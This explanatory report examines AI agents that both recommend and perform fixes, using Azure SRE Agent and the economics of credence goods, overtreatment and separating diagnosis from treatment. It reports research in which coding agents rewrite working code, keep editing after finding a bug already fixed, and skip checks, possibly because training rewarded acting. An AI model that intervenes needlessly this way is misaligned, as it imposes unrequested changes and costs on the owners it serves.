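# AI Agents That Both Recommend an Intervention and Perform It

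## The double role and the terms needed to discuss it

Some AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, both judge whether something needs fixing and fix it. People have long combined these roles too. A surgeon examines a patient, recommends an operation and performs it, and dentists and car mechanics work in much the same way. The arrangement is convenient, but people have long worried that whoever does the work will recommend too much of it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in medicine and repair work, and their terms fit AI agents fairly well.

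Azure SRE Agent is a clear example. Microsoft sells it to companies that run software on its cloud service, Azure. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The product's documentation describes an incident at 3:47 a.m., when an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours and that nobody has recently released new code. It also finds in its records that a restart resolved a similar incident in January, and it recommends a restart. In "Review" mode, it shows Approve and Deny buttons and waits for a response. In "Autonomous" mode, it restarts the service immediately. After the restart in either mode, it checks memory use again, finds it at 42%, and marks the incident resolved.

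The customer chooses the mode, but the defaults differ. According to Microsoft's *Run modes* guide, an agent as a whole defaults to Review, while an incident response plan defaults to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems. It also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to Autonomous.

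A restart clears a program's memory whatever had filled it, so the fall to 42% in the second reading does not show that the service needed one. Memory use might have levelled off without a restart once an overnight job finished. Or a fault in the code might be leaking memory, in which case the restart would only delay the next alert by a few hours. The January incident is weak evidence of a recurring fault, yet the agent cites the January restart as a reason for this one. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (Fernainy, Frederickson and Menendez, 2026) describes the same error among surgeons as outcome bias. A good result makes the decision look sound, whatever the reasoning behind it, and the surgeon decides the same way next time.

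Clients of mechanics and surgeons are in no better position. Emons (1997) points out in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones had worn out. Similarly, a patient gets along as well after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. Later trouble is also hard to interpret. A wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist missed something.

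The owner of a cloud service has an advantage over the patient, because the agent logs every action with its reasons and the owner may employ engineers who could investigate for themselves. But the owner bought the agent so that engineers would not have to do that work at four in the morning.

### Terms

Diagnosis is deciding whether a problem calls for an intervention and, if so, which one, such as reading the memory figures and deciding on a restart. Treatment is carrying out the intervention, such as surgery, a car repair, a code change or the restart. An integrated agent is a person, firm or AI system that does both, like a surgeon who operates on her own advice. Separation is any arrangement that gives the two jobs to different parties or stops the diagnosing party from gaining from the treatment. A familiar example is a doctor who prescribes a drug that a pharmacist sells.

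A credence good is a service whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. The needless appendix operation is an example. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term, adding to an existing classification that covered goods buyers can judge before purchase and goods they can judge by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates these two types with clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, whose quality a drinker learns by drinking it.

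Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, show why a customer may not notice an unnecessary repair. Suppose a car has either a minor or a major fault, and the mechanic performs either a minor or a major repair. In three of the four combinations, the car runs afterwards. Only a customer who had a major fault and got a minor repair finds out that something went wrong. A customer who needed oil but got a new engine also has a working car, and can't tell from it that the repair was excessive.

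Economists have names for the three ways sellers of such services can go wrong. The car repairs in the table follow the leaking cooler example in *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), and the server cases are hypothetical.

| Term | Car repair | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overtreatment: more treatment than the problem needs | The mechanic replaces the cooler where a new gasket would have stopped the leak | The agent restarts a service whose memory use was about to level off |
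| Undertreatment: too little treatment to solve the problem | The mechanic replaces only the gasket, and the broken cooler soon leaks again | The agent restarts a service whose code leaks memory, and the alert returns the next night |
| Overcharging: billing for more than the seller provided | The mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a cooler | The vendor bills for more computing than the agent used |

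Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced something, which guards against overcharging. It guards against overtreatment only if the customer can also see whether the part had failed. An agent's activity log provides similar evidence. It shows that the restart took place, but a reader needs much more skill to tell from it whether the restart was necessary.

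Supplier-induced demand occurs when a buyer follows a better-informed supplier's advice and buys more than an informed buyer would choose. For example, a patient agrees to a scan that she would have declined had she known what her doctor knows. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer treat the phrase as a synonym for overtreatment, but overtreatment can also occur without inducement, as when a patient insists on a useless scan and gets it. Health economists often use a stricter definition, which Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, takes from the economist Thomas McGuire. It requires the physician to steer the patient against the physician's own view of what is best for that patient, so a doctor who sincerely believes in a useless operation does not induce demand by recommending it.

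Action bias is a tendency, whatever its cause, to act when doing nothing would be right. A coding agent shows it when it rewrites code that already works. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in every model tested. The medical term for the pattern is commission bias. Fernainy and colleagues give the example of recommending a shoulder replacement for mild arthritis before the patient has completed a course of non-surgical care.

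The alternative is abstention, an agent's decision to change nothing. Abstention is correct if the situation needed no change and incorrect otherwise, so an agent that never acts is no better than one that always does. Agents can also recognize the need to abstain too late. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentAbstain* that some agents cancelled a flight before noticing the reason to leave it alone.

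### Three causes of needless action

A needless restart may happen because somebody earns from it, because training rewarded acting, or because the agent got the diagnosis wrong.

Economists have mostly had revenue in mind as the cause, and Azure SRE Agent's price list shows how it could arise with software. Microsoft charges a fixed four units an hour for as long as the agent exists, plus a variable amount for the text that the underlying AI model reads and writes. In the company's worked examples, which use the most expensive model on its list, investigating an incident costs about 35.5 units, while diagnosing and fixing a failed software deployment costs about 86.5. The variable charge doesn't increase while the agent waits for approval. Microsoft therefore takes in more revenue when the agent makes a repair after diagnosing the problem.

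The incentive looks mild, since the fixed charge alone comes to 96 units a day, and a price list is not evidence that the incentive has any effect. The agent does not receive the money, so revenue could change its recommendations only through the people at Microsoft who choose the default settings, the instructions and the model. Where revenue is the cause, the remedy is to change who earns what. Separating doctors from pharmacies does this, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer note, because the prescriber makes no profit on the sale. Under some conditions, suitable prices alone are enough.

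An agent can learn a tendency to intervene during training, even if it has no financial incentive to do so. Developers improve coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If nearly every practice task contains a real bug, a model that always edits will score well and won't learn to leave working code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest this as the likely source of the bias they measured, though they do not claim to have demonstrated it. They also report that agents often edited the code even after establishing that somebody had already fixed the bug, so a mistaken diagnosis cannot explain those edits.

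Something similar may happen to people. Fernainy and colleagues write that surgical training instils a readiness to intervene. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services more often than other participants, possibly because of habits they formed as apprentices.

Rearranging the bill would leave such a habit untouched. The remedy has to reach the training, and researchers have begun to try this on models that answer questions:

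- *Paying for refusal.* *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) uses mathematics problems, some of them unanswerable. On those, the model earns a reward of 1 for writing "I don't know" and 0 for any substantive answer.
- *Adjusting the payment to the question.* *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, starts from the point that a plain right-or-wrong reward teaches nothing about when to decline. Its method first estimates how often the model gets each question right, then pays more for declining the ones it usually gets wrong. Declining is also less work than searching, so the method transforms that estimate in a way meant to encourage searching. A separate correction deals with the refusal rate, which fluctuates during training: the payment drops when refusals run above the expected rate and rises when they run below it.
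- *Changing the mix of tasks.* *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions, with an objective that also discouraged redundant reasoning. The models guessed less afterwards.

Declining to answer is simpler than declining to repair, because an agent usually has to investigate before it can know that nothing needs repair. At this stage, it is reasonable to hope that the method carries over to repair.

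An agent may also recommend an unnecessary intervention through plain error. Its monitoring data may be incomplete, or it may never run the test that would have shown the bug to be gone. Gloaguen and colleagues found that coding agents often skipped that test. Such an agent needs better information, a required check before it intervenes, or a second opinion from someone who reads the evidence afresh. Changing the fee structure or retraining the agent will not fix a faulty memory gauge. The line between error and learned habit is blurry, however, since the agent may have learned to skip the test during training.

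Counting needless actions does not distinguish these causes, because each adds the same restart to the total. Caesarean sections show the difficulty. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on why doctors perform them, found six studies in which staff tended to operate without medical need to "do something" rather than wait out an uncertain labour. It also reports a survey of 403 obstetricians in Brazil, in which 67.5% thought vaginal birth carried the higher risk of a lawsuit if complications arose and 0.5% thought caesareans did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite evidence that caesarean rates also vary with the difference in fees. One hospital's total could include operations done for all of these reasons, along with some honest misjudgements. Fear of a lawsuit is also a self-interested motive that would not show up in a fee schedule, so the list of three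 is incomplete for human experts.

Johnson makes the corresponding point about statistics on medical care, that a quantity of care different from what is best for patients does not prove that doctors induced it. To identify the cause of needless restarts, investigators have to change one factor at a time and hold the others constant. If the restarts fall when the vendor moves to a flat fee, revenue was contributing to them. If they fall when the agent gets better data, error was contributing. If they continue after the agent has recorded that nothing is wrong, a learned tendency is the most likely cause.

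Even then, the causes can reinforce one another. Fernainy and colleagues observe that pay tied to productivity strengthens a surgeon's existing inclination to operate. Similarly, a firm that earns from every repair has less reason to train a bias toward repair out of its software.

### Why clients accept the double role

Having one party do both jobs often saves time and money, which economists call economies of scope. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of a broken part inside a gearbox. The repair is more or less a by-product of finding the fault, and a second diagnosis would reveal nothing that the repair does not. They think the savings are large in surgery too. They see no such savings in prescribing and preparing drugs, which helps explain why it is practical to separate those two jobs.

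Microsoft argues for its agent on similar grounds. It describes an engineer who investigates a problem in five minutes and then spends another ten finding the right screen, confirming the change and checking the result. An agent that has just done the investigation can act immediately, using the evidence and the record of past incidents it already has. Customers who want only the diagnosis can set the agent to "ReadOnly" or have it open a ticket for a human engineer, but the fix then takes longer.

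The savings appear real. Microsoft reports running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services. It says they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved engineers over 20,000 hours, or a little over half an hour per incident. However, the incident figure is a count of treatments and doesn't show how many of those incidents would have resolved on their own.

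## What economic theory predicts when one expert diagnoses and treats

Economists have tried to work out when having one expert both diagnose and treat leaves the customer worse off, despite the convenience. Their answer depends mostly on prices, and it is more favorable to combining the two roles than popular distrust of mechanics would suggest.

### From Arrow to a general model

Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, observed that what patients buy from doctors is largely information. A patient can't judge the value of a diagnosis beforehand as she could that of a loaf of bread, because if she knew enough to do so she would already have the information. Arrow thought that markets handle information badly and that other institutions develop to fill the gap. Professional norms may be one of these institutions. Nintil's *Kenneth Arrow on the welfare economics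 of medical care, a critical assessment* lists, among the features Arrow saw in medicine, the expectation that a doctor's advice on further treatment is free of self-interest.

Ten years later Darby and Karni considered sellers who do act on self-interest. They traced the problem to customers buying the diagnosis and the repair from one firm because that is cheaper, which gives the firm a reason to prescribe more repair than the problem needs. But the more a firm prescribes, the more customers try somewhere else, so it stops exaggerating at the point where prescribing a little more would lose as much as it earned. The economist David Dranove built a similar limit into a 1988 model of demand inducement by doctors. In his model, patients have some idea of how ill they are and know that the doctor earns from treating them, so they are more likely to refuse when a doctor recommends treatment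 too aggressively.

By the early 2000s, economists had built many models of experts who both diagnose and treat. Some predicted fraud, some predicted honest service, and some predicted that customers would waste money on second opinions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reproduced most of these results in a single model by changing a few assumptions about what customers can check, how much customers differ from one another, and whether they can leave after the diagnosis.

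### The standard model in numbers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) runs the model with AI agents as buyers and sellers, using a design taken from an earlier laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. A customer has either a big problem or a small one, each with probability 0.5, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to her. The big treatment solves either problem and costs the expert 6. The small treatment solves only the small problem and costs him 2. The expert learns which problem she has through a free diagnosis that is always right. Experts post their prices first, then the customer picks an expert and must accept what he recommends.

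Suppose the customer can see which treatment she gets, and the expert charges 7 for the big one and 3 for the small one. He earns a markup of 1 on either, so he would gain nothing from a false diagnosis. On average, she pays 5 and has a net benefit of 5.

Now suppose he charges 8 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one. He makes a profit of 2 on the big one and 1 on the small one, so he sells everyone the big one. Half of his customers needed only the small one, and he spends 6 on treating each of them when 2 would have been enough. That wastes 0.5 × 4 = 2 per customer on average. The customer now keeps 2 instead of 5. The expert gains 1 of the 3 she loses, and the other 2 goes on unnecessary parts and labour.

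At prices of 7 and 4, the expert has the opposite incentive and sells everyone the small treatment. Half of them still have their problem afterwards. The loss is 3 per customer, which in this example is more than the loss from overtreatment.

In the model, even a tiny gap between the markups has the same effect as a large one, because a purely selfish expert considers nothing else. Real experts have consciences and reputations, so a small gap probably matters less to them.

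Dulleck and Kerschbamer argue that experts would post 7 and 3 because customers use the prices to work out what the expert will do. A customer expects to keep 2 at prices of 8 and 3, but 5 if she goes to a rival who posts 7 and 3, so competition pushes experts toward equal markups. Even a monopolist would choose equal markups, because it can take the whole gain and honest service makes that gain largest. Honest service creates a total gain of 6 per customer, compared with 4 if everyone gets the big treatment and 3 if everyone gets the small one.

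If the customer has no better alternative, the monopolist's honest prices are 12 and 8, which average 10. But a customer who hears that she has the big problem then owes 12 for something worth 10 to her, and she would leave if she could. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later work by Fong and colleagues in which the monopolist can sometimes earn more by overtreating or undertreating everybody when customers are free to refuse.

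The result also requires customers to know what each treatment costs the expert, because a price list shows only prices and not markups. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that this is a very strong assumption. They suggest that garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate may be an example of equal markups in practice. I expect this to hold only in a busy garage, where an hour on a needless job displaces an hour of other paid work. In an empty garage, the longer job brings in more money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make the same point about taxis, where a detour costs the driver another fare at rush hour but almost nothing when the streets are quiet.

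An expert with market power can also exploit differences between customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that such an expert may sell a real diagnosis at a high price to customers whose problem is probably small, and sell the others the big treatment straight away at a bargain price. Some customers in the second group are overtreated, even though nobody has deceived them about the prices. This overtreatment disappears if experts compete freely.

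### What customers can check and what experts must answer for

So far the customer could see which treatment she got. Economists call this verifiability, and it prevents the expert from doing the small treatment and billing for the big one. A second protection, liability, prevents the expert from giving only the small treatment for a big problem. The table shows the predictions for selfish experts who compete in whole-number prices, when a customer who stays away keeps 1.6. The first three rows follow Erlei and Meub, and the last applies a condition from Dulleck and Kerschbamer to the same numbers.

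| Protection | Fraud it rules out | Prices (big, small) | Customer keeps | Expert earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3, any lower price | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | Overcharging | 7, 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | Undertreatment | 5, any lower price | 5 | 1 |
| Both | Overcharging and undertreatment | 7, 3 or 6, 4 | 5 | 1 |

With no protection, the expert always does the small treatment and bills for the big one. Customers expect this. They have an even chance of a cure worth 10, so they will pay at most 3, and half of them are not cured. The total gain per customer falls from 6 to 3.

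Under liability alone, the expert has to solve the problem, but the customer can't see how he did it, so the expert always bills the higher price. Competition brings that price down to 5, so he loses 1 on each big problem and makes 3 on each small one. He overcharges everyone with a small problem, yet customers pay the same on average as they would for honest service. He never overtreats, because the big treatment would cost him 4 more and bring in nothing extra. Dulleck and Kerschbamer compare this arrangement, which amounts to a fixed price, to the American health plans that provide care for a set amount per member.

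If both protections hold, the expert's only remaining temptation is to overtreat, so it is safe to put the higher markup on the small treatment. A taxi fare with a fixed starting charge works in roughly this way, because it makes several short rides more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

Neither protection directly forbids overtreatment. Customers can't detect it, so a court couldn't enforce a ban, and prices have to discourage it instead. A software agent's activity log comes close to providing verifiability, but it doesn't prevent overtreatment either. The choice of treatment still depends on what the agent or its vendor gains from each option.

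Liability and verifiability both protect customers less in practice than in the model. A bad repair may hold for months, and a warranty long enough to cover it would also cover faults the mechanic didn't cause and give the owner less reason to look after the car. In medicine, good treatment often fails, so failure is poor evidence of undertreatment. Verifiability is limited too, because a driver shown an old filter may not know whether it came from her car. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in laboratory experiments, liability worked about as well as predicted and verifiability helped very little.

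### What separation saves and what it costs

If nobody can set the right prices, the alternative is to separate diagnosis from treatment. A diagnostician who receives a flat fee and sells no treatment earns the same whatever he recommends, so he has no reason to exaggerate.

In the overtreatment case, with prices of 8 and 3, separating diagnosis from treatment would save the 2 per customer that the integrated expert wastes. But a second party would have to take over the case, read the findings and perhaps repeat part of the examination. By this report's arithmetic, separation pays only if that handover costs less than 2 per customer. If prices are already 7 and 3, separation saves nothing and only adds the cost of the handover. The break-even point also depends on the mix of problems. The waste is 3.6 per customer if nine in ten have the small problem, which would justify a more expensive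 handover, but only 0.4 if one in ten has it.

The handover cost is the loss of economies of scope when one expert diagnoses and another treats. Dulleck and Kerschbamer measure this loss by the cost of a diagnosis, since the second expert has to repeat it. Where the loss is large, as in surgery and car repair, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer think separating the two roles is more likely to replace one inefficiency with another.

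The same figure of 2 appears when customers choose to seek second opinions. Under liability without verifiability, and ignoring profit, the fixed price is 4, so customers with small problems subsidise those with big ones. A specialist can offer only the small treatment, for a little over 2, and turn away customers with big problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that this attracts customers whenever a diagnosis costs less than 2. The experts who treated both kinds of problem are left with the big ones and have to charge 6, and half of all customers end up paying for two diagnoses. Backyard garages and authorised dealers divide car repair in roughly this way.

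Collusion can remove all the benefit of separating diagnosis from treatment. At prices of 8 and 3, whoever performs the treatment earns 1 more for each customer who gets the big treatment unnecessarily, and could offer the diagnostician most of that extra profit for a false referral. A diagnostician on a flat fee has no financial reason to refuse even a small bribe. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, accept that if nobody can detect such side payments, two experts will behave exactly like one.

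### When a careful diagnosis takes effort

A flat fee also gives the diagnostician no reason to look closely. This problem doesn't appear in the model because the model assumes that diagnosis is free and perfect.

Equal markups keep the expert honest because he earns the same from either treatment, but for the same reason they give him no incentive to diagnose carefully. Suppose a proper examination costs him 0.5 in time and trouble, and nobody can tell whether he did it. At prices of 7 and 3, he earns 1 if he guesses and 0.5 if he examines the customer first, so he guesses. Bester and Dahm prove that, in general, equal markups produce a real diagnosis only if the diagnosis costs nothing.

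Their own model is somewhat more realistic. The expert's findings can be wrong. If the small treatment fails, the customer can have the big one later, but she dislikes the delay. Only she knows whether the small treatment worked, so payment can depend on her report of the outcome but not on the outcome itself.

This example uses the usual numbers in their formulas and assumes that findings are accurate and that a delay halves the value of everything after it. A careful diagnosis is worth up to 2 per customer. The best contract for a single expert pays him 6 for the big treatment and 3.5 for the small one, and requires him to provide the big treatment at no further charge if the small one fails. Under this contract, he breaks even on average if he guesses, whichever treatment he picks. Examining customers earns him 1.5 on each one with a small problem, or 0.75 per customer on average, before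 the cost of the examination. He will therefore examine customers only if it costs him less than 0.75, although it would be worth doing at any cost up to 2.

A larger penalty for failure would make the expert more careful, but if the customer paid less after a failure, she would report one whether or not it had happened.

The problem disappears when one expert diagnoses and prescribes, and a second has a contract to carry out whatever the first prescribes. In the same example, Bester and Dahm's scheme pays the two experts as follows, excluding any fixed sums the parties agree to pay each other.

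| Outcome | Diagnostician receives | Treating expert receives | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big treatment at once | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Small treatment works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Small treatment fails, big one follows | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The customer pays 10 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying. The diagnostician receives the value of the outcome minus the cost of the treatment, so he bears the full cost of a bad recommendation. Before the cost of examining, he averages 6 if he examines everyone and 4 if he doesn't, whichever treatment he guesses. He therefore examines whenever it costs him less than 2, which is exactly when it is worth doing. The scheme needs a second expert because the money the diagnostician loses after a failure goes to the treating expert, not back to the customer. Bester and Dahm show that the scheme reaches the best possible outcome however much the customer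 dislikes delay.

This is a stronger argument for separation than the usual one, because it covers careless as well as dishonest diagnosis. But the payment scheme it requires is very different from a flat fee, and I doubt that many clinics could run it. A customer who pays 10 for a cure worth 10 gains nothing, so the diagnostician would have to give her part of his earnings in advance, and he would then lose money whenever the small treatment failed. The treating expert does best when the small treatment fails, so in practice he might botch it, though the model rules this out. Bester and Dahm also assume that the handover is free, and they note that an earlier model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, in which experts compete to give opinions, remained inefficient even with separation.

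Customers can also separate diagnosis from treatment themselves, by taking the expert's advice and buying the treatment somewhere cheaper. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) studies experts who compete with sellers that offer no diagnosis. The experts can't sell below cost. To show that he won't recommend the big treatment to everyone, an expert has to sell it at cost, diagnose for free and recover the cost of his effort from the small treatment. If an examination costs 0.5, he has to charge 6 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one, and pay at least 2 in compensation if the small one fails.

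A discounter sells the small treatment for 2. If a second trip costs the customer less than 1, she gets the expert's advice and then goes to the discounter. The expert isn't paid for his diagnosis, so he stops diagnosing. Under some conditions, experts examine only some customers and recommend the small treatment to the rest without examining them. Because customers can't fully trust the advice, they stay with the expert for the compensation that comes with it. If a second trip costs 0.75, then by the paper's formula, experts examine six customers in seven.

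Many repair shops charge for the diagnosis and waive the fee if the customer has the work done there. The fee stops people from getting a free diagnosis and taking it to another shop, but waiving it encourages them to have the same shop do both jobs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that an expert can abuse this arrangement by skipping the examination, recommending a big repair, saying the parts will take weeks to arrive, and keeping the fee when the customer goes elsewhere.

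### The same arithmetic in training

All of these experts respond to money, and training rewards can shift an AI agent's decisions in the same direction. The calculation below is this report's own.

Suppose a repair costs 6 and is worth 10 if the system needs it and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance that the system needs it is *p*, repairing gains the owner 10*p* − 6 on average and not repairing gains 0, so the owner wants the agent to repair when *p* is above 0.6. An agent whose training reward equals the owner's gain will tend to learn that threshold.

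If the agent also receives 2 points for every completed action and nothing for abstaining, acting scores 10*p* − 4 and the threshold drops to 0.4. When there is an even chance that the repair is needed, the agent gains 1 point on average by making it, while the owner loses 1. A bonus of 6 points lowers the threshold to zero, so the agent repairs anything it is shown.

Nobody earns anything from these extra repairs, and the agent may have judged the odds correctly each time. Better monitoring data would make its estimate of *p* more precise but would not change the threshold.

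Giving the agent the same 2 points for abstaining returns the threshold to 0.6, much like equal markups for a mechanic. But if those 2 points were the whole reward, the agent would have no reason to investigate, which is Bester and Dahm's objection to equal markups. Part of the reward therefore has to depend on whether the decision was right. Developers can arrange that on practice tasks they built themselves, where they know which bugs are real.

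## Laboratory games and undercover visits with human experts

To test these predictions on people, researchers need to know which treatment each customer needed. Ordinary records rarely show this. A bill for a new engine, for example, doesn't show what condition the old one was in. Economists get around this in two ways. In the laboratory, they assign problems to customers at random and observe how sellers respond. In the field, they send undercover customers whose teeth, car or cough they have already assessed, and compare the expert's advice with that assessment.

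### Students as sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter played the standard game with 936 undergraduates. Each group of four sellers and four customers traded for 16 rounds, using the costs and values from the last section's example. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points. As in the model, the diagnosis was always right, so nobody could overtreat because of a misdiagnosis.

The researchers switched four conditions on and off: liability, verifiability, competition (customers choose among four sellers) and reputation (customers can recognise a seller they have dealt with before). That makes 16 combinations. The table shows results for the eight without reputation.

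| Protection | Competition | Customers who traded | Share of the possible gain achieved | Big problems undertreated | Small problems overtreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 18% | 53% | 6% |
| None | Yes | 73% | 13% | 73% | 8% |
| Verifiability | No | 50% | 16% | 60% | 5% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 88% | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Liability | No | 82% | 84% | Ruled out | 2–3% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | 92% | Ruled out | 6% |
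| Both | No | 82% | 81% | Ruled out | 3% |
| Both | Yes | 98% | 88% | Ruled out | 12% |

Without competition, verifiability made no difference, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. That prediction assumes sellers post equal markups on both treatments, and only about 4% of price lists in that condition had them. The most popular prices were 8 for the big treatment and 6 for the small one. These look fair, because an honest seller and his customer would each gain 3 on average. But the seller makes 4 on the small treatment and 2 on the big one, so he has a reason to undertreat, and most sellers did.

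Customers learned slowly. After a round in which the treatment worked, 57% of them traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Without liability or competition, they averaged about 1 point a round, less than they would have earned by not trading.

The low overtreatment figures are weak evidence that sellers would resist an incentive to overtreat, because sellers almost never posted prices that created one. When they posted equal markups under verifiability, they overtreated 40% of the customers with small problems, although they gained nothing by it.

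Spite or envy may explain this. At prices of 8 and 4, the seller earns 2 either way, but a customer with a small problem keeps 6 after the small treatment and only 2 after the big one. A seller who dislikes seeing the customer come out ahead can prevent that by providing the big treatment, at no loss of profit. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe later work building on this idea, in which equal markups keep selfish and kind sellers honest but fail with hostile ones, while liability works with all of them. Sellers differed a great deal under verifiability alone, with 39% always providing the small treatment and 16% always providing the right one.

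In the follow-up, *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, the researchers set the prices themselves. They ran two versions with different price lists, and the results differed significantly only in overtreatment. That difference came entirely from one pair of prices, 8 and 3, which only one version included. At these prices, discussed in the last section, the seller earns 2 from the big treatment and 1 from the small one. So people do respond when the markup favours the bigger treatment.

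Competition cut prices by about 2 points and brought in more customers, but it did not make sellers honest. Under verifiability, overtreatment rose from 5% to 13% with competition, and to 19% when customers could also recognise sellers. One possible reason is that customers notice undertreatment and high prices and can punish both by going elsewhere, but never notice overtreatment. Reputation helped mainly where customers had no other protection, reducing overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible.

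Chen, Pan and Ding (2023), in *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?*, found similarly mixed results in a game where physicians had different costs that patients could not see. Their theory predicted that competition would make physicians honest. In the experiment, competition raised the cure rate because more patients came when prices were lower, but physicians also mistreated patients more often.

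The students in the 2011 game earned about 14 euros each for an hour and a half, and they had no licence to lose and no patient in front of them. This could bias the results in either direction, because a real surgeon has more to gain from a needless operation but also more reason to feel bad about it. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

### Fees for each service and fixed fees for each patient

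Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, ran a somewhat more realistic, medical version of these experiments. They asked medical students to choose how many services, from 0 to 10, to provide to each of 15 imaginary patients. Some students worked under fee-for-service, which pays for every service. The rest worked under capitation, which pays a fixed sum per patient, so each extra service reduces the physician's income.

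Each patient had one number of services that was best for them. The screen showed how much each choice would earn the physician and how much it would benefit the patient. To give the patients' benefits real consequences, the researchers paid them to a charity, which spent the money on cataract operations at a hospital in Masvingo, Zimbabwe. A student who provided too many services therefore reduced the money available for these operations.

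The students provided about 33% fewer services under capitation than under fee-for-service. They overtreated patients under fee-for-service and undertreated them under capitation, though they did not simply maximise their income under either. Patients who needed little care did better under capitation, and patients who needed a lot did better under fee-for-service. Switching from fee-for-service to capitation to stop overtreatment is therefore likely to leave the sickest patients worse off.

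Keser, Montmarquette and colleagues (2014), in *Custom-made healthcare*, gave every physician in their laboratory both fee-for-service and capitation patients, in case the two groups of students had differed by chance. The same physician provided considerably more care to a fee-for-service patient than to a capitation patient with the same illness.

The effect also appears among practising physicians. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite an experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues in which practising physicians, medical students and other students all provided more services under fee-for-service. They also cite an experiment by Green in which physicians overtreated far more under fee-for-service than under fixed pay, even when a bonus for good results was added. Such a bonus does little to prevent overtreatment, because an unnecessary service leaves the patient's health no worse, so the physician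 still collects the bonus.

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their task was much simpler than a doctor's work and that the stakes were low. The patients in the experiment were also fully insured and accepted whatever the physician chose. A real patient might refuse a tenth service or complain about receiving only two.

### Two physicians instead of one

In both schemes, one physician still decides on the treatment and provides it. Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested splitting these roles between two physicians. In their baseline, a single physician diagnoses the patient, recommends a treatment and receives its price. In the separated version, one physician diagnoses and prescribes for free, and another provides the treatment and receives its price.

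In the baseline, physicians overtreated often. They also undertreated sometimes, which the theory had not predicted. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report the effects of separation:

| Outcome | Change when a second physician treats |
|---|---|
| Overtreatment | Fell by 26% |
| Undertreatment | Rose by 19% |
| Efficiency | Rose by 5%, not statistically significant |

Prices fell too. The theory predicts the drop in overtreatment. Undertreatment may have risen because nothing stops an indifferent or mildly hostile prescriber from undertreating, although Greiner and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this explanation.

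A smaller rise in undertreatment can offset a larger fall in overtreatment because each case of undertreatment often does more harm. In the last section's example, each needless big treatment wastes 4 and each undertreated big problem loses 6, so two more cases of undertreatment offset the gain from three fewer cases of overtreatment.

The efficiency gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. In a real clinic, it would also have to outweigh any losses from the handover. On this evidence, separation is a good way to reduce overtreatment, but it is doubtful whether it makes patients better off overall.

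Diagnosis was free in the experiment, but outside a laboratory somebody has to pay the first physician. Greiner and colleagues therefore ran a version in which both physicians set their own prices. The two prices together often exceeded what the patient could expect to gain, so patients stayed away and nobody was cured or earned anything.

The last section's numbers illustrate this. A cure is worth 10, and the right treatment costs 4 on average. Suppose the first physician charges 2 for the diagnosis and the second charges 6 on average for the treatment. The patient pays 8 and gains 2. Either physician could add 1.5 to his price and she would still come, because she would pay 9.5. If both add 1.5, the total is 11 and she stays at home. Each physician keeps all of his own increase, but when the patient stays away, the other physician loses income too. A single physician who set both prices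 would see the total and keep it below 10.

Theory also predicted that the physician with more bargaining power would take more of the profit, but this did not happen either. The fairly narrow practical lesson is that when two parties each set a price, someone needs to monitor the total, such as an insurer, an employer or a regulator who fixes at least one of the prices.

An alternative to using two physicians is to keep one but charge separately for the diagnosis, so that he can earn his living from that and has less need to sell treatment. Tang's *Three Essays on Health Policy and Private Health Care in China* describes an earlier version of the study that compared the two approaches. Patients in that experiment could refuse treatment after hearing the diagnosis. Using two physicians improved honesty and efficiency more than charging separately did.

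### A second opinion

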